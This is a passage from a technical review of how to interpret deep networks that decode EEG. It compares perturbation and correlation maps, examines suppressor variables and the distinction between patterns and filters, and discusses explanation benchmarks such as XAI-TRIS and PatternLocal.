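Schirrmeister and colleagues also averaged the absolute correlations over classes and electrodes to get one frequency profile, which had clear peaks in the alpha, beta and gamma bands. They compared this profile with the accuracy of decoders that used common spatial patterns, the technique behind FBCSP, to tell two movements apart from a single frequency band. These accuracies peaked at similar frequencies, so the network responded most strongly at the frequencies where band power best separates the movements.

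In the scalp maps, higher gamma amplitude over the hand area on one side of the brain raised the output for the opposite hand. The gamma maps also separated the hand and foot areas, which Schirrmeister and colleagues describe as a first for this kind of map in noninvasive EEG. Lower alpha amplitude over the left hemisphere's hand area raised the right-hand output, as expected. But the same map had a positive area over the right hemisphere that does not match the alpha changes in the recordings.

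The gamma patterns for the hands were much more focused in the perturbation maps than in the maps that correlate gamma power with the class labels. Schirrmeister and colleagues suggest that perturbation maps might therefore locate brain activity more precisely. A more focused map isn't enough to show this, because if five neighbouring electrodes pick up the same activity, a network can rely mostly on one of them, and its map will then be more focused than the activity it decodes.

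The paper describes no untrained baseline for these maps. This matters little for the signed scalp maps, because random weights would produce random signs that tend to cancel over 14 subjects. It matters more for the overall profile of absolute values, which cannot cancel, because random filters can respond to amplitude too. The profile's match with the single-band decoders is therefore better evidence of learning than the size of its values.

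Together, the signs, frequencies and locations are strong evidence that the deep network uses band power, something the correlation maps could not establish.

### Amplitude and phase in the hidden layers

In *Hierarchical internal representation of spectral features in deep convolutional networks*, Hartmann, Schirrmeister and Ball extended the test to hidden layers. They trained the deep network separately for each of the 14 subjects, using all 128 electrodes, and reached a mean accuracy of 88.6%.

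They multiplied the amplitudes by random factors centred on 1 instead of adding noise. Added noise of a fixed size changes the EEG proportionally less where it is strong than where it is weak. If the amplitude is 100 at 10 Hz and 5 at 80 Hz, noise with a standard deviation of 1 is 1% of the first and 20% of the second. Added noise can also push a very small amplitude below zero. An amplitude of 0.5 plus noise of −1 gives −0.5, which is a wave of the original strength turned upside down. Factors close to 1 change all amplitudes by similar proportions and keep them positive.

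The choice of noise also affects the frequency profile, which shows the response per unit of amplitude with additive noise and per percent change in amplitude with multiplicative noise. In the example, switching to multiplicative noise would increase the response at 10 Hz by a factor of 20 relative to the response at 80 Hz. Profiles from studies that used different kinds of noise are therefore hard to compare.

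For each filter, Hartmann and colleagues averaged the changes over all units before correlating them with the noise. This isolates responses that do not depend on phase. If a filter copies a wave, a stronger wave raises some of its outputs and lowers others, so the average stays the same. But if the filter follows the wave's strength, all its outputs move in the same direction and the average changes.

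In a separate test of sensitivity to phase, the researchers shifted the phase of each frequency by a random angle, the same at every electrode to preserve the timing between electrodes. They then correlated each filter's outputs before and after the shift. A shift of 60 degrees lowers this correlation from 1 to 0.5 for a filter that copies a single wave, while the correlation stays at 1 for a filter that follows only the wave's strength. They then correlated the drop in correlation with the shift. A repeat of this test should use the absolute size of the shift, because shifts of 60 and −60 degrees have the same effect and would cancel.

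In these tests, the networks switched from phase to amplitude in layer 2 for high gamma, layer 3 for beta and layer 4 for alpha. The inputs that drove the filters most strongly lost these frequencies in a similar order. Sine waves fitted to the median of these inputs covered all three bands in layer 1. High-gamma frequencies disappeared in layer 2, beta frequencies disappeared in layer 3, and alpha frequencies became much rarer in layer 4.

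Hartmann and colleagues interpret this as different layers specialising in extracting the amplitudes of different bands. They suggest testing whether one convolutional layer per EEG band is a natural design for such networks.

Learning isn't needed to explain why layer 1 showed hardly any amplitude sensitivity. Before the first nonlinear function, a stronger wave cannot change a filter's average output. If the researchers recorded layer 1's outputs before that function, any weights would have given this result.

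### Does pooling explain the order of the bands?

Hartmann and colleagues report no control with an untrained network. A short calculation, not in their paper, shows that pooling could produce the same order without any specialisation.

The first pooling step covers three samples, or 12 milliseconds. Its outputs are 12 milliseconds apart, so the second step covers 36 milliseconds and the third covers 108.

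One cycle lasts 10–20 milliseconds in the high-gamma band, 33–77 in the beta band and 77–143 in the alpha band. The first three pooling steps therefore cover about one cycle of high gamma, beta and alpha, in that order. Taking the maximum over a whole cycle keeps the amplitude and discards most of the phase.

The table illustrates this with the lowest value an output can take at any phase, for a wave of amplitude 1. The values hold if the convolutions between the pooling steps pass the wave on unchanged. A value of −1 means the output can follow the wave down to its trough, and a value near 1 means the output hardly depends on phase.

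| Rhythm | Before pooling | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Hz | −1 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| 20 Hz | −1 | −0.88 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| 10 Hz | −1 | −0.97 | −0.54 | 0.99 |

In this calculation, which uses no learned weights, the largest jump comes at step 1 for the gamma wave, step 2 for the beta wave and step 3 for the alpha wave. These steps come just before layers 2, 3 and 4, where phase sensitivity vanished in the trained networks.

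The falling sampling rate also matches the order of the bands, but the phase is lost because pooling takes the maximum. The lower sampling rate would not remove the phase by itself. A 20 Hz wave sampled 28 times per second looks like a wave of about 8 Hz, which still shifts whenever the original does.

In this account, training still determines which frequencies the filters pass on, and this may explain why the networks respond to alpha, beta and high gamma in particular. Pooling would explain only why each band changes from phase to amplitude in a certain layer.

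The most direct control is to repeat both tests on untrained networks with the same architecture, after running recordings through them so that batch normalisation works properly. If phase sensitivity disappears in the same layers, the architecture is enough to explain the order. If the untrained networks stay sensitive to alpha phase into layer 4, training must have contributed.

A second control is to change the timing of the pooling steps and retrain the network. The original recordings were sampled at 5,000 Hz, so the researchers could resample them to 500 Hz instead of 250 Hz. The first three pooling steps would then cover 6, 18 and 54 milliseconds. If the pooling explanation is right, each band should lose its phase about one layer later. If the layers specialise by band regardless of pooling, the bands should stay at the same layers as before.

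### From movements to errors

Two studies from 2017 used the same architecture with a stride of 2. If the pooling length stayed at three, the first three pooling steps cover 12, 24 and 48 milliseconds, and alpha phase should still be present in layer 4. Neither study tested the hidden layers, but both computed perturbation maps for the outputs. These maps show how the method behaves when band power is not the obvious feature.

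Völker, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Transfer Learning for Error Decoding from Non-Invasive EEG*, trained networks to detect errors from brain activity. In one task, 31 people had to press a button quickly with the left or right hand and sometimes used the wrong hand. In the other, four people used their EEG to control a robot through a computer menu that sometimes carried out the wrong command. The researchers perturbed the voltage at each moment as well as the amplitudes of rhythms.

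In both tasks, the networks responded most strongly to voltage 300–500 milliseconds after the error at electrodes along the middle of the head, which matches a known brain response to errors. The frequency maps peaked in the alpha band and in the delta band, which covers the slowest rhythms. The delta peak may reflect the same brain response. A deflection that lasts 200 milliseconds consists mostly of slow waves, and because it follows every error at about the same time, the phases of these waves are similar in every trial. Perturbing their amplitudes would then reveal the network's response to the deflection.

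The scalp patterns differed between the two tasks. For example, the error output rose with more delta power at electrodes near the front and middle in the button task, but with less delta power over the right motor cortex in the menu task. Networks trained on one task also failed on the other, with accuracies of 42–49% compared with 50% for guessing. Völker and colleagues suggest that the different features may explain this failure, though the maps for the menu task come from only four people.

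Behncke, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2017), in *The signature of robot action success in EEG signals*, decoded whether people were watching a robot succeed or fail. They did not publish their frequency maps, which were "rather noisy-looking". The voltage maps were clearer. For example, when a robot arm spilled liquid, the networks responded to voltage over the visual areas at about 3.1 and 3.7 seconds into the video.

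Other evidence suggests that band power played little role here. In the task where robots tried to lift a ball, FBCSP reached only 52–53% with two classes, while a linear decoder that used voltages reached 58%. In the pouring task, the deep network's accuracy across participants correlated at 0.91 with the linear decoder's and at only 0.29 with FBCSP's. This makes the movement results more credible, because the method does not produce their peaks in the alpha, beta and gamma bands for every EEG network.

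In a student project, *From human to artificial neural networks*, Bürgi and Gilgil (2020) found that three convolutional architectures gave similar alpha maps for a person imagining movements. Maps looked atypical for people whose EEG the networks decoded poorly. A strange map for one subject may reflect a network that learned little, so it's worth checking the accuracy before looking for an explanation in the brain.

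### Removing a whole band

The small perturbations of 2017 don't show whether a network needs a frequency band, but a larger intervention can address this. Csaky (2023), in *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches*, shuffled magnetic brain recordings one frequency at a time and measured how much accuracy fell in decoding which of 118 images people were seeing. Repeating this for groups of four neighbouring sensors gave a frequency profile for each location. These profiles are easy to interpret because they measure how much accuracy depends on each frequency.

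Recent studies have applied such tests to EEG foundation models, large networks trained on many unlabelled recordings and then adapted to particular tasks. *EEG-FM-Audit* (2026) removed one frequency band at a time and measured the change in performance. Several models depended mainly on the alpha and beta bands in tasks known to affect those bands. Models that first convert the EEG into a fixed vocabulary of discrete codes were especially sensitive to changes in the delta band, while models with continuous representations were sensitive to a wider range of frequencies.

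Accuracy may fall after a band is removed because the network has lost information that it uses, or because the altered signal is unlike anything in its training data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also altered the inputs of foundation models trained only on clean data, but treated the fall in performance as a measure of how fragile their representations are. Retraining the network without the band, as the 2017 study did for frequencies below 4 Hz, does not show which cause is responsible, because it tests only whether the task requires the band.

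Ma and Wang (2026), in *EEG-Xplain*, removed one band from one channel at a time. They calculated the effect with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the network's sensitivity along a straight path from the filtered signal to the original. Summed over time, this is

$$BA_{c,b} = F(x) - F(x_{c,b})$$

where $F$ is the output for a class, $x$ is the recording and $x_{c,b}$ is the recording without band $b$ in channel $c$. Only the two ends of the path matter for the sum, so running the network twice would give the same number without any gradients.

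In a network that distinguished people with depression from healthy people, alpha activity at the back of the head contributed to the output for healthy people. This fits the strong alpha rhythm usually found there at rest. Gamma activity contributed over wide areas, and Ma and Wang suspect that it comes partly from muscles and tiny eye movements. A perturbation can correctly show that a network uses a frequency band even when the activity in that band doesn't come from the brain.

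They checked how well several attribution methods ranked channels and time segments, by masking these one at a time and measuring the effect on the output. They did not run this check for frequency bands. For channels, the results depended heavily on the network. Occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records the change in output, gave a ranking that correlated with the check at 0.991 for one model and −0.412 for another. Since occlusion is itself a perturbation method, the second value suggests that details such as how much of the signal is hidden at once and what replaces it can matter a great deal.

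### Tests with a known answer

In *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models*, Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou (2026) tested five foundation models by adding oscillations they had designed to the input, each in the delta, theta, alpha or beta band. They trained a linear classifier to identify the band from the change in a model's internal outputs. The classifier could do this with much weaker oscillations for REVE and LaBraM than for the other three models.

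This shows that information about a band reaches the internal outputs. To test what the models' decisions depend on, the researchers trained linear classifiers to recognise epileptic seizures from these outputs. They then added three kinds of signal to recordings without seizures: a rhythm typical of seizures, a repeating spike-and-wave pattern, and pink noise of the same power. The table gives the change in the predicted probability of a seizure for these classifiers and, for comparison, for one that used only the power spectrum.

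| | Seizure rhythm | Spike-and-wave | Pink noise | Mean of the two patterns minus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVE | +0.113 | +0.097 | −0.053 | +0.158 |
| LaBraM | +0.131 | +0.055 | +0.115 | −0.022 |
| Power spectrum | +0.117 | +0.103 | +0.083 | +0.027 |

Pink noise raised LaBraM's predictions about as much as the seizure patterns did. Without this control, LaBraM would have seemed to recognise seizure rhythms better than REVE does. An analyst who adds alpha to a recording and sees an output rise should also add the same power in another form before concluding that the network responds to alpha. The 2017 maps partly control for this, because all frequencies were perturbed in the same way and the effects differed between bands.

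Avramidis and colleagues also showed that the information a network carries can differ from the information it uses. When they scrambled the electrode positions in LaBraM, its internal outputs changed by about 80% of their original size, but its accuracy in decoding imagined movements fell by only 1.2 percentage points. REVE's internal outputs changed slightly less, but its accuracy fell by 11.5 points. However, LaBraM had less accuracy to lose because it started at 35% with four classes.

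*EEG-PRISM* (2026) converts attributions for individual time points and channels into attributions for frequency bands. The paper tested this method on simulated EEG in which each class had its own band. With all four attribution techniques tested, the highest-scoring band was almost always the correct one.

This is an easy test, because only one band distinguishes each class and an accurate network has to use it. In real recordings, alpha and beta power fall together during movement, so knowing how the data arose is not enough to determine which of them a network uses. A harder test would be to build a decoder by hand that uses only beta power and run it on recordings in which alpha and beta power vary together. A correlation map would show both bands, but a perturbation map should show only beta. Any alpha effect well above chance in the perturbation map would be an error of the method.

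### Unnatural inputs and local effects

A perturbed trial can be unlike any real EEG even if the network still classifies it correctly. Brain activity reaches many electrodes at once, but the 2017 method changes each electrode independently. Suppose an output depends on the difference in alpha amplitude between two neighbouring electrodes. A brain source that reaches both equally does not affect this output, but the perturbation map would show a large effect at each electrode, with opposite signs. The analyst can test the response to a realistic source by changing all the electrodes together, in proportion to how strongly the source reaches each one.

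The noise is also independent across frequencies. In a trial of 1,125 samples, the alpha band from 7 to 13 Hz contains about 27 separate frequencies, and their random changes mostly cancel. If each amplitude changes by about 3%, the band's average amplitude changes by only about 0.6%, whereas it might fall by half during a real movement. Using one random factor for the whole band would produce a more realistic change and a larger correlation.

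With such small changes, the map describes only how the network responds near the original trials. If an output jumps when alpha amplitude falls below 5 microvolts, and all the trials have amplitudes near 10, changes of a few percent have no effect and the map is blank at that electrode, even though halving the amplitude would change the decision. Averaging can also hide effects. If more alpha raises the output in half of the trials and lowers it equally in the other half, the correlation is zero.

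The analyst can also multiply the whole band by several factors, such as 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, and plot the output against the factor. The small perturbations give a fair picture if the plot is a straight line through the original value, but not if it shows a threshold or a U-shape. For more natural changes, the analyst can exchange the alpha amplitudes of a right-hand trial and a rest trial. All the amplitudes then come from real recordings, although their combination with the other rhythms may still be unusual.

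Testing each band separately misses combinations. A network might respond to alpha only when gamma is high, or it might need either alpha or beta but not both. In the second case, removing one of the two bands would barely affect accuracy, but removing both could reduce it to chance. Testing every pair of three bands takes only three more runs. Testing every pair of 128 electrodes would take 8,128, so it makes sense to group the electrodes by region first.

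## Why correlation and perturbation maps disagree

In the 2017 perturbation maps, increasing the alpha amplitude over the right side of the head raised the network's right-hand output. But in the recordings, alpha falls on both sides when a hand moves, so right-hand trials have less alpha over the right side than rest trials do. Schirrmeister and colleagues warned that the map reflects the network's behaviour and does not imply that alpha rose in the data. The network might have been removing noise that the two sides share.

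Suppose that alpha amplitude averages 10 microvolts on both sides of the head at rest, and that moving the right hand lowers it by 4 on the left and by 2 on the right. From trial to trial, alpha also drifts up or down by as much as 5 microvolts, by the same amount on both sides. An amplitude of 7 on the left could then occur at rest or during the movement. But the right amplitude minus the left is always 0 at rest and 2 during the movement. A network that computes this difference makes no errors, and raising the right amplitude alone raises its right-hand output. Over the recorded trials, the same output correlates negatively with the right amplitude, which is lower when the hand moves. At the right electrode, a correct perturbation map would therefore be positive and a correct correlation map negative.

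Shared noise is only one possible explanation. Moving the left hand lowers alpha most on the right, so high alpha there is evidence against left-hand movement, and a network can use it by raising the right-hand output. The softmax also depends only on the differences between the four outputs, so adding the same multiple of right-side alpha to all of them would change every class's map but not the predictions. Subtracting the mean of the four outputs before computing the maps removes this ambiguity.

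### A worked example with three inputs

Let $s$ be a signal with variance 1, and let $n$ and $m$ be noise terms with variance 4, all mutually independent. The network receives $x_1 = s + n$, $x_2 = n$ and $x_3 = s + m$ as inputs. The input $x_2$ is a suppressor, meaning it carries no information about the signal but helps the network by cancelling the noise in $x_1$.

A unit that computes $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $s$ exactly. Its output has covariance 1 with $x_1$, and $x_1$ has variance 5, so their correlation is $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$. The output's correlation with $x_2$ is 0. For the perturbation map, the analyst adds independent noise $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$ of equal variance to the inputs. The output changes by $\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$, which correlates at 0.71 with $\varepsilon_1$ and −0.71 with $\varepsilon_2$. The table compares this unit with one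 that copies $x_1$.

| Unit | Map | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2$ | Correlation | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | Perturbation | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | Correlation | 1 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| $x_1$ | Perturbation | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the subtracting unit, the correlation map gives $x_1$ and $x_3$ the same value, although the unit ignores $x_3$. The map shows no correlation at $x_2$, although the unit depends on it. For the copying unit, the value at $x_2$ is 0.89, although the unit ignores $x_2$.

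A unit's correlation with a suppressor measures how much noise is left in the unit's output. A unit that cancels only half the noise, $x_1 - 0.5x_2$, has a correlation of 0.71 with $x_2$. If training moves a unit from copying $x_1$ to computing $x_1 - x_2$, its correlation with $x_2$ falls from 0.89 to 0. Subtracting the untrained map from the trained map would then give a strongly negative value at an input the network has just learned to use.

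### Patterns and filters

The disagreement follows from a general rule for linear units. If a unit computes $h = \sum_j w_j x_j$, its covariance with input $i$ is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x_i, h) = \sum_j \operatorname{Cov}(x_i, x_j)\,w_j, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{x}, h) = C\mathbf{w}$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. For $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example,

$$C\mathbf{w} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

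Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call the weights $\mathbf{w}$ a filter because they extract a signal from the recording. The pattern describes how strongly that signal appears in each channel. For a single unit, it is $\mathbf{a} = C\mathbf{w}/\operatorname{Var}(h)$. For several units with correlated outputs, the inverse of their covariance matrix replaces $1/\operatorname{Var}(h)$.

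A correlation map resembles the pattern, and a perturbation map resembles the filter:

$$r_i^{\text{correlation}} = a_i\,\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_i}, \qquad r_i^{\text{perturbation}} = \frac{w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}}$$

Here $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_i$ are the standard deviations of the output and of input $i$. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ makes the correlation map differ somewhat from the pattern. For example, if a signal reaches two electrodes equally strongly but one is much noisier, the pattern has equal values at both, while the correlation map is weaker at the noisier one.

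The two maps have the same shape for every linear unit only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Scaling each perturbation to its input's standard deviation corrects for unequal variances. Any disagreement that remains for a linear unit comes from correlations between the inputs.

A suppressor can get a larger weight than the input that carries the signal. Haufe and colleagues constructed two classes whose means differ only in channel 1. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for channel 1 and 0.04 for channel 2. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92, but it has to give channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix gives a pattern that is zero at channel 2. They conclude that one can infer from two non-zero weights only that the signal is present in at least one channel.

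Time points can also be suppressors. A classifier that detects the response to a stimulus may subtract the activity before the stimulus as a baseline. A perturbation map over time would then show a strong effect before the stimulus.

Brain researchers now routinely convert weights into patterns. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* did this for magnetic recordings because raw weights often fall on sources that only help cancel noise. It used the patterns' absolute values, since the class labels, the model's regularization and correlations between sources can affect the signs. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* inverts the matrix of spatial filters used in methods such as FBCSP to compute patterns, which let researchers check whether the extracted activity comes from the sensorimotor areas.

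### Why EEG electrodes share noise

Electrical activity from each brain source spreads through the head and reaches many electrodes. The voltage at an electrode is therefore a weighted sum of the activity of all sources, plus noise. Schirrmeister and colleagues note that sources unrelated to the task often affect the EEG more strongly than task-related sources do.

Suppose a source in the hand area has variance 1 and reaches electrode A at full strength and a neighbouring electrode B at half strength. A stronger source elsewhere, with variance 9, reaches both at full strength. The two electrodes then have a correlation of 0.99, so a unit that copies A also has a correlation of 0.99 with B, even though it does not use B. A unit that subtracts B from A removes the stronger source and isolates the hand-area source, but its correlation map is weaker, with values of only 0.32 at A and 0.16 at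 B.

Electrodes also share band power, because the powers of independent sources add up at each electrode on average. A broad, strong area on a correlation map may therefore mean that many filters pass on a dominant rhythm. Subtracting an untrained network's map removes part of this effect but can't distinguish an electrode the trained network uses from a neighbour that records nearly the same signal.

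### Where the linear rule stops holding

For a nonlinear unit, a small perturbation measures the slope of the output at each trial's own values, and the perturbation map averages these slopes over trials. If the inputs jointly follow a normal distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma keeps the rule intact, with the average slopes in place of the weights:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{x}, h) = C\,E[\nabla h]$$

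Band power is not normally distributed, because it is never negative and has occasional large bursts. With skewed inputs, the rule can fail completely. For example, if an input is −1 in two thirds of the trials and 2 in the rest, and the unit outputs the input's square, then the output is 1 or 4 and its correlation with the input is exactly 1. The slope of the square is −2 in the first group and 4 in the second, so the average slope over all trials is zero and the perturbation map is blank.

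It also matters whether the network cancels noise in the voltages or in the band power. Suppose that $s$ and $n$ are voltages, electrode 1 records $s + n$, electrode 2 records $n$, and the network computes the mean square of their difference. The result is the power of $s$. Raising the amplitude at electrode 2 by a small fraction $\delta$ changes it to

$$\overline{(s - \delta n)^2} = \overline{s^2} - 2\delta\,\overline{sn} + \delta^2\,\overline{n^2}$$

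If the phases of $s$ and $n$ are unrelated, the middle term is positive as often as negative and averages out over trials. The last term is the same for increases and decreases, so it does not produce a correlation. The perturbation map is therefore blank at electrode 2. The correlation map is also blank there if the powers of $s$ and $n$ vary independently. But if electrode 2 fell off, the output would become the power of $s + n$. An analyst can find such a suppressor only by removing the electrode or perturbing its phase.

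If some of $s$ also reaches electrode 2, raising the amplitude there subtracts more of $s$ and lowers the computed power. This is another possible explanation for the 2017 result. Right-hand movements lower alpha on the left, so a network could raise its right-hand output when the computed left-side power falls. If the network subtracts a right-side electrode to compute that power, more alpha at that electrode would then raise the right-hand output.

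### Benchmarks with known suppressors

Nobody knows for certain which inputs in real recordings are suppressors, so researchers have built datasets in which they do know. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defined an important feature as one that depends statistically on the class, and found that many popular explanation methods performed poorly when suppressors were present. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extended the test to nonlinear problems. In its images, the class depends on shapes made of four squares on a noisy background. Smoothing the noise makes pixels beside a shape share noise with pixels inside it, so a network can use the background to remove noise from the shape. *EXACT* (2024) gathered several such datasets on one platform.

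Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapted patterns to nonlinear networks. They illustrate the problem with two signals and a shared noise source $d$:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The class depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. The best classifier computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$. The correlation and perturbation maps of this product are both blank when averaged over all trials, because every effect changes sign from trial to trial. Around a single trial, the slopes for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are $s_2$, $s_1$ and $s_1 - s_2$. If $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -2$, the slopes are −2, 1 and 3, so the suppressor $x_3$ has the largest slope.

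Their method, PatternLocal, starts from a linear approximation of the network around one input. It then measures how each input feature varies with the output of this approximation among similar training examples. In the example, the suppressor's value becomes zero, but that calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. With normally distributed data and a very narrow, round neighbourhood, the features inside it are almost uncorrelated, so the pattern reverts to the slopes of the approximation and the suppressor's value is nonzero again. The result therefore depends on the choice of neighbourhood. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned this choice on validation images for which they knew the right answer, but nobody has such answers for an EEG recording.

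PatternLocal was tested on 40,000 images from the XAI-TRIS design, with classifiers that were more than 90% accurate. It outperformed the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes or when the shapes moved and rotated. With moving shapes on smooth noise, simple edge detectors that ignore the network did as well or better. In a further test with small images, the other methods got worse as shared noise gradually replaced independent noise, while PatternLocal stayed stable. This is good evidence that PatternLocal helps with shared noise in particular.

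The results were less clear for brain scans with artificial lesions. The table compares PatternLocal with integrated gradients and with LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs for altered versions of one input. The distance measures how far the assigned importance lies from the lesions, and 0 is a perfect score. The "top regions" are those with importance above 0.9.

| Method | Distance, all regions | Distance, top regions | Importance outside lesions, all regions | Importance outside lesions, top regions |
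|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |

PatternLocal has the shortest distance only if one looks at the top regions. Even there, integrated gradients places less of its importance outside the lesions on average, though its results vary greatly between images. PatternLocal is also at a disadvantage because it works with whole image patches, which rarely match a lesion's outline.

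### Removing the correlations beforehand

Suppressors work through correlations between inputs, so an analyst could try to remove these correlations before training by whitening the inputs, which makes them uncorrelated with equal variances. For a linear unit, the correlation and perturbation maps of the whitened inputs have the same shape. But each whitened input is a mixture of the original inputs, so a value on the map no longer belongs to a single electrode.

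Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested 16 explanation methods with five whitening transformations on small XAI-TRIS images. They also calculated the best classifier's weights for a case with one informative input and one suppressor. Only partial regression, which replaces each input with the part the other inputs cannot predict, reduced the suppressor's weight to zero.

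Partial regression turns $x_1 = s + n$ into $s$, as intended, but it also turns $x_2 = n$ into $0.2n - 0.8s$, which has a correlation of −0.89 with the signal $s$. The classifier no longer needs $x_2$, the former suppressor, but a correlation map would mark it strongly because it now carries information about the class.

On the images, partial regression was among the weakest transformations. Three others whiten all pixels together while keeping each one close to its original, and these brought average scores nearly to the level of images with independent noise. The gains varied between explanation methods and networks. Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection, particularly when there are more underlying sources than inputs. EEG is probably such a case, since far more than 128 sources can contribute to 128 electrodes.

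### Importance that reflects the input's strength

Explanations can also mark an input for reasons unrelated to information or suppression. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images were partly covered by a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had the watermark, so it carried no information about the class but could act as a suppressor. A third version had no watermarks.

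The networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark. Their score for separating the classes (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer depended on the class. Yet five explanation methods gave similar results for all networks. The watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45–67% of the variation in the area's relative importance, and whether the network had trained on informative or uninformative watermarks explained only 2–3%.

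Some of this importance may still correctly describe the networks. Those trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images but 0.85 on images where watermarks depended on the class, so the unfamiliar watermarks did affect their outputs. Another test is harder to explain this way. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, and trained new networks. The pictures were the same and the networks performed about as well, but for some methods the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. Integrated gradients, for example, multiplies the average slope by the input's distance from a reference value, so an input's size directly affects its importance.

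The study used one type of network, default settings and photographs, and it did not test correlation or perturbation maps. Strong rhythms could still cause a similar problem in EEG, because multiplicative noise gives them more weight in a perturbation map. An analyst can check for this by computing the same map for a network trained on shuffled labels. If alpha also dominates that map, the strength of alpha in the recordings is a likely reason.

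### Does a suppressor deserve credit?

The benchmarks count importance assigned to a suppressor as an error. One objection is that an account of a network should include everything the network depends on. The unit $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal perfectly, and replacing $x_2$ by zero reduces its correlation with the signal from 1 to 0.45. An engineer relying on an explanation that left out $x_2$ would not know that a fault in the sensor supplying $x_2$ would corrupt the output.

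A widely used requirement for explanation methods, called sensitivity, supports this objection. If two inputs differ in a single feature and the network's outputs differ, that feature must receive some importance. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) defend a competing requirement, that a feature should receive importance only if it is statistically associated with the class. No method can satisfy both for the unit $x_1 - x_2$. Under sensitivity, $x_2$ must receive importance because changing it alone changes the output, but the other requirement rules this out because $x_2$ is independent of the signal.

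Tests of explanation methods differ on whether suppressors should count as important. XAI-TRIS penalises methods for assigning importance to suppressors. Faithfulness tests remove the features that a method ranks highest and measure the change in the network's performance, so they reward doing so. A method can therefore do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

Whether a network "uses" a feature also depends on how the feature changes. If the noise source $n$ becomes stronger, $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together and the output $x_1 - x_2$ stays the same. If only the sensor for $x_2$ drifts, the output changes. Haufe and colleagues question the phrase "using a feature" because of such cases. The phrase is still meaningful if the analyst specifies whether the change happens at the sensor or at its source. The 2017 perturbations changed each electrode separately, so their results apply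 to changes at the sensor.

The pattern is the better guide for questions about the data. A surgeon deciding which tissue to spare needs to know where a brain signal comes from, and a large weight on a noise-cancelling channel could point to the wrong place. The pattern shows only where the signal reaches the electrodes, so finding its origin in the brain takes another step. The designer of a brain-computer interface mainly needs accurate decoding, and the suppressor helps with that. In the watermark experiment, networks trained with uninformative watermarks did equally well on images with and without them. Changing such a network to ignore the watermark would be unnecessary and might lower its accuracy.

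An analyst can learn more by comparing each input's correlation with the class and its effect on the output:

| Input's correlation with the class | Output responds to a perturbation | Output does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly above chance | The network uses an informative input | The input is informative, but the network probably ignores it |
| At chance level | Probably a suppressor | No sign that the input matters |

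The table is reliable only for roughly linear relations. In the example with $s_1$ and $s_2$, no input correlates with the class, although $x_1$ and $x_2$ together determine it once the noise is removed. A network that has memorised its training trials may also respond to an input that neither carries information nor cancels noise.

Right-side alpha in the 2017 study belongs in the upper left cell, since it differs between the movements and affects the network's output. The unexpected sign of that effect suggests that the network compares right-side alpha with alpha elsewhere. Raising alpha amplitude on both sides at once would test this. If the network subtracts a shared fluctuation, its right-hand output should change much less than when only one side is raised.

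## Features spread over many filters, and filters the network can do without

A network can combine the filters of a layer just as it combines electrodes, so a layer can carry information about alpha power even if each of its filters correlates only weakly with it. The 2017 maps show the average of the correlations for individual filters. This average mixes how much information a layer carries about a feature with how the layer distributes that information across its filters.

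### What an average over filters measures

Suppose a layer has 100 filters whose outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If one filter outputs exactly the alpha power and the other 99 are uncorrelated with it, the mean absolute correlation is 0.01. If alpha power is instead the sum of all 100 outputs, each filter accounts for 1% of the variance in alpha power, so every correlation is √0.01 = 0.1, and so is the mean. This is ten times as high as in the first case, but in both cases a single weighted sum of the outputs gives alpha power exactly, so the next convolution can use it equally easily.

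A linear read-out measures this access directly. It is a linear regression that predicts the feature from all the filters of a layer together:

$$\hat F = b + \sum_{f=1}^{K} w_f h_f, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (F-\hat F)^2}{\sum (F-\bar F)^2}$$

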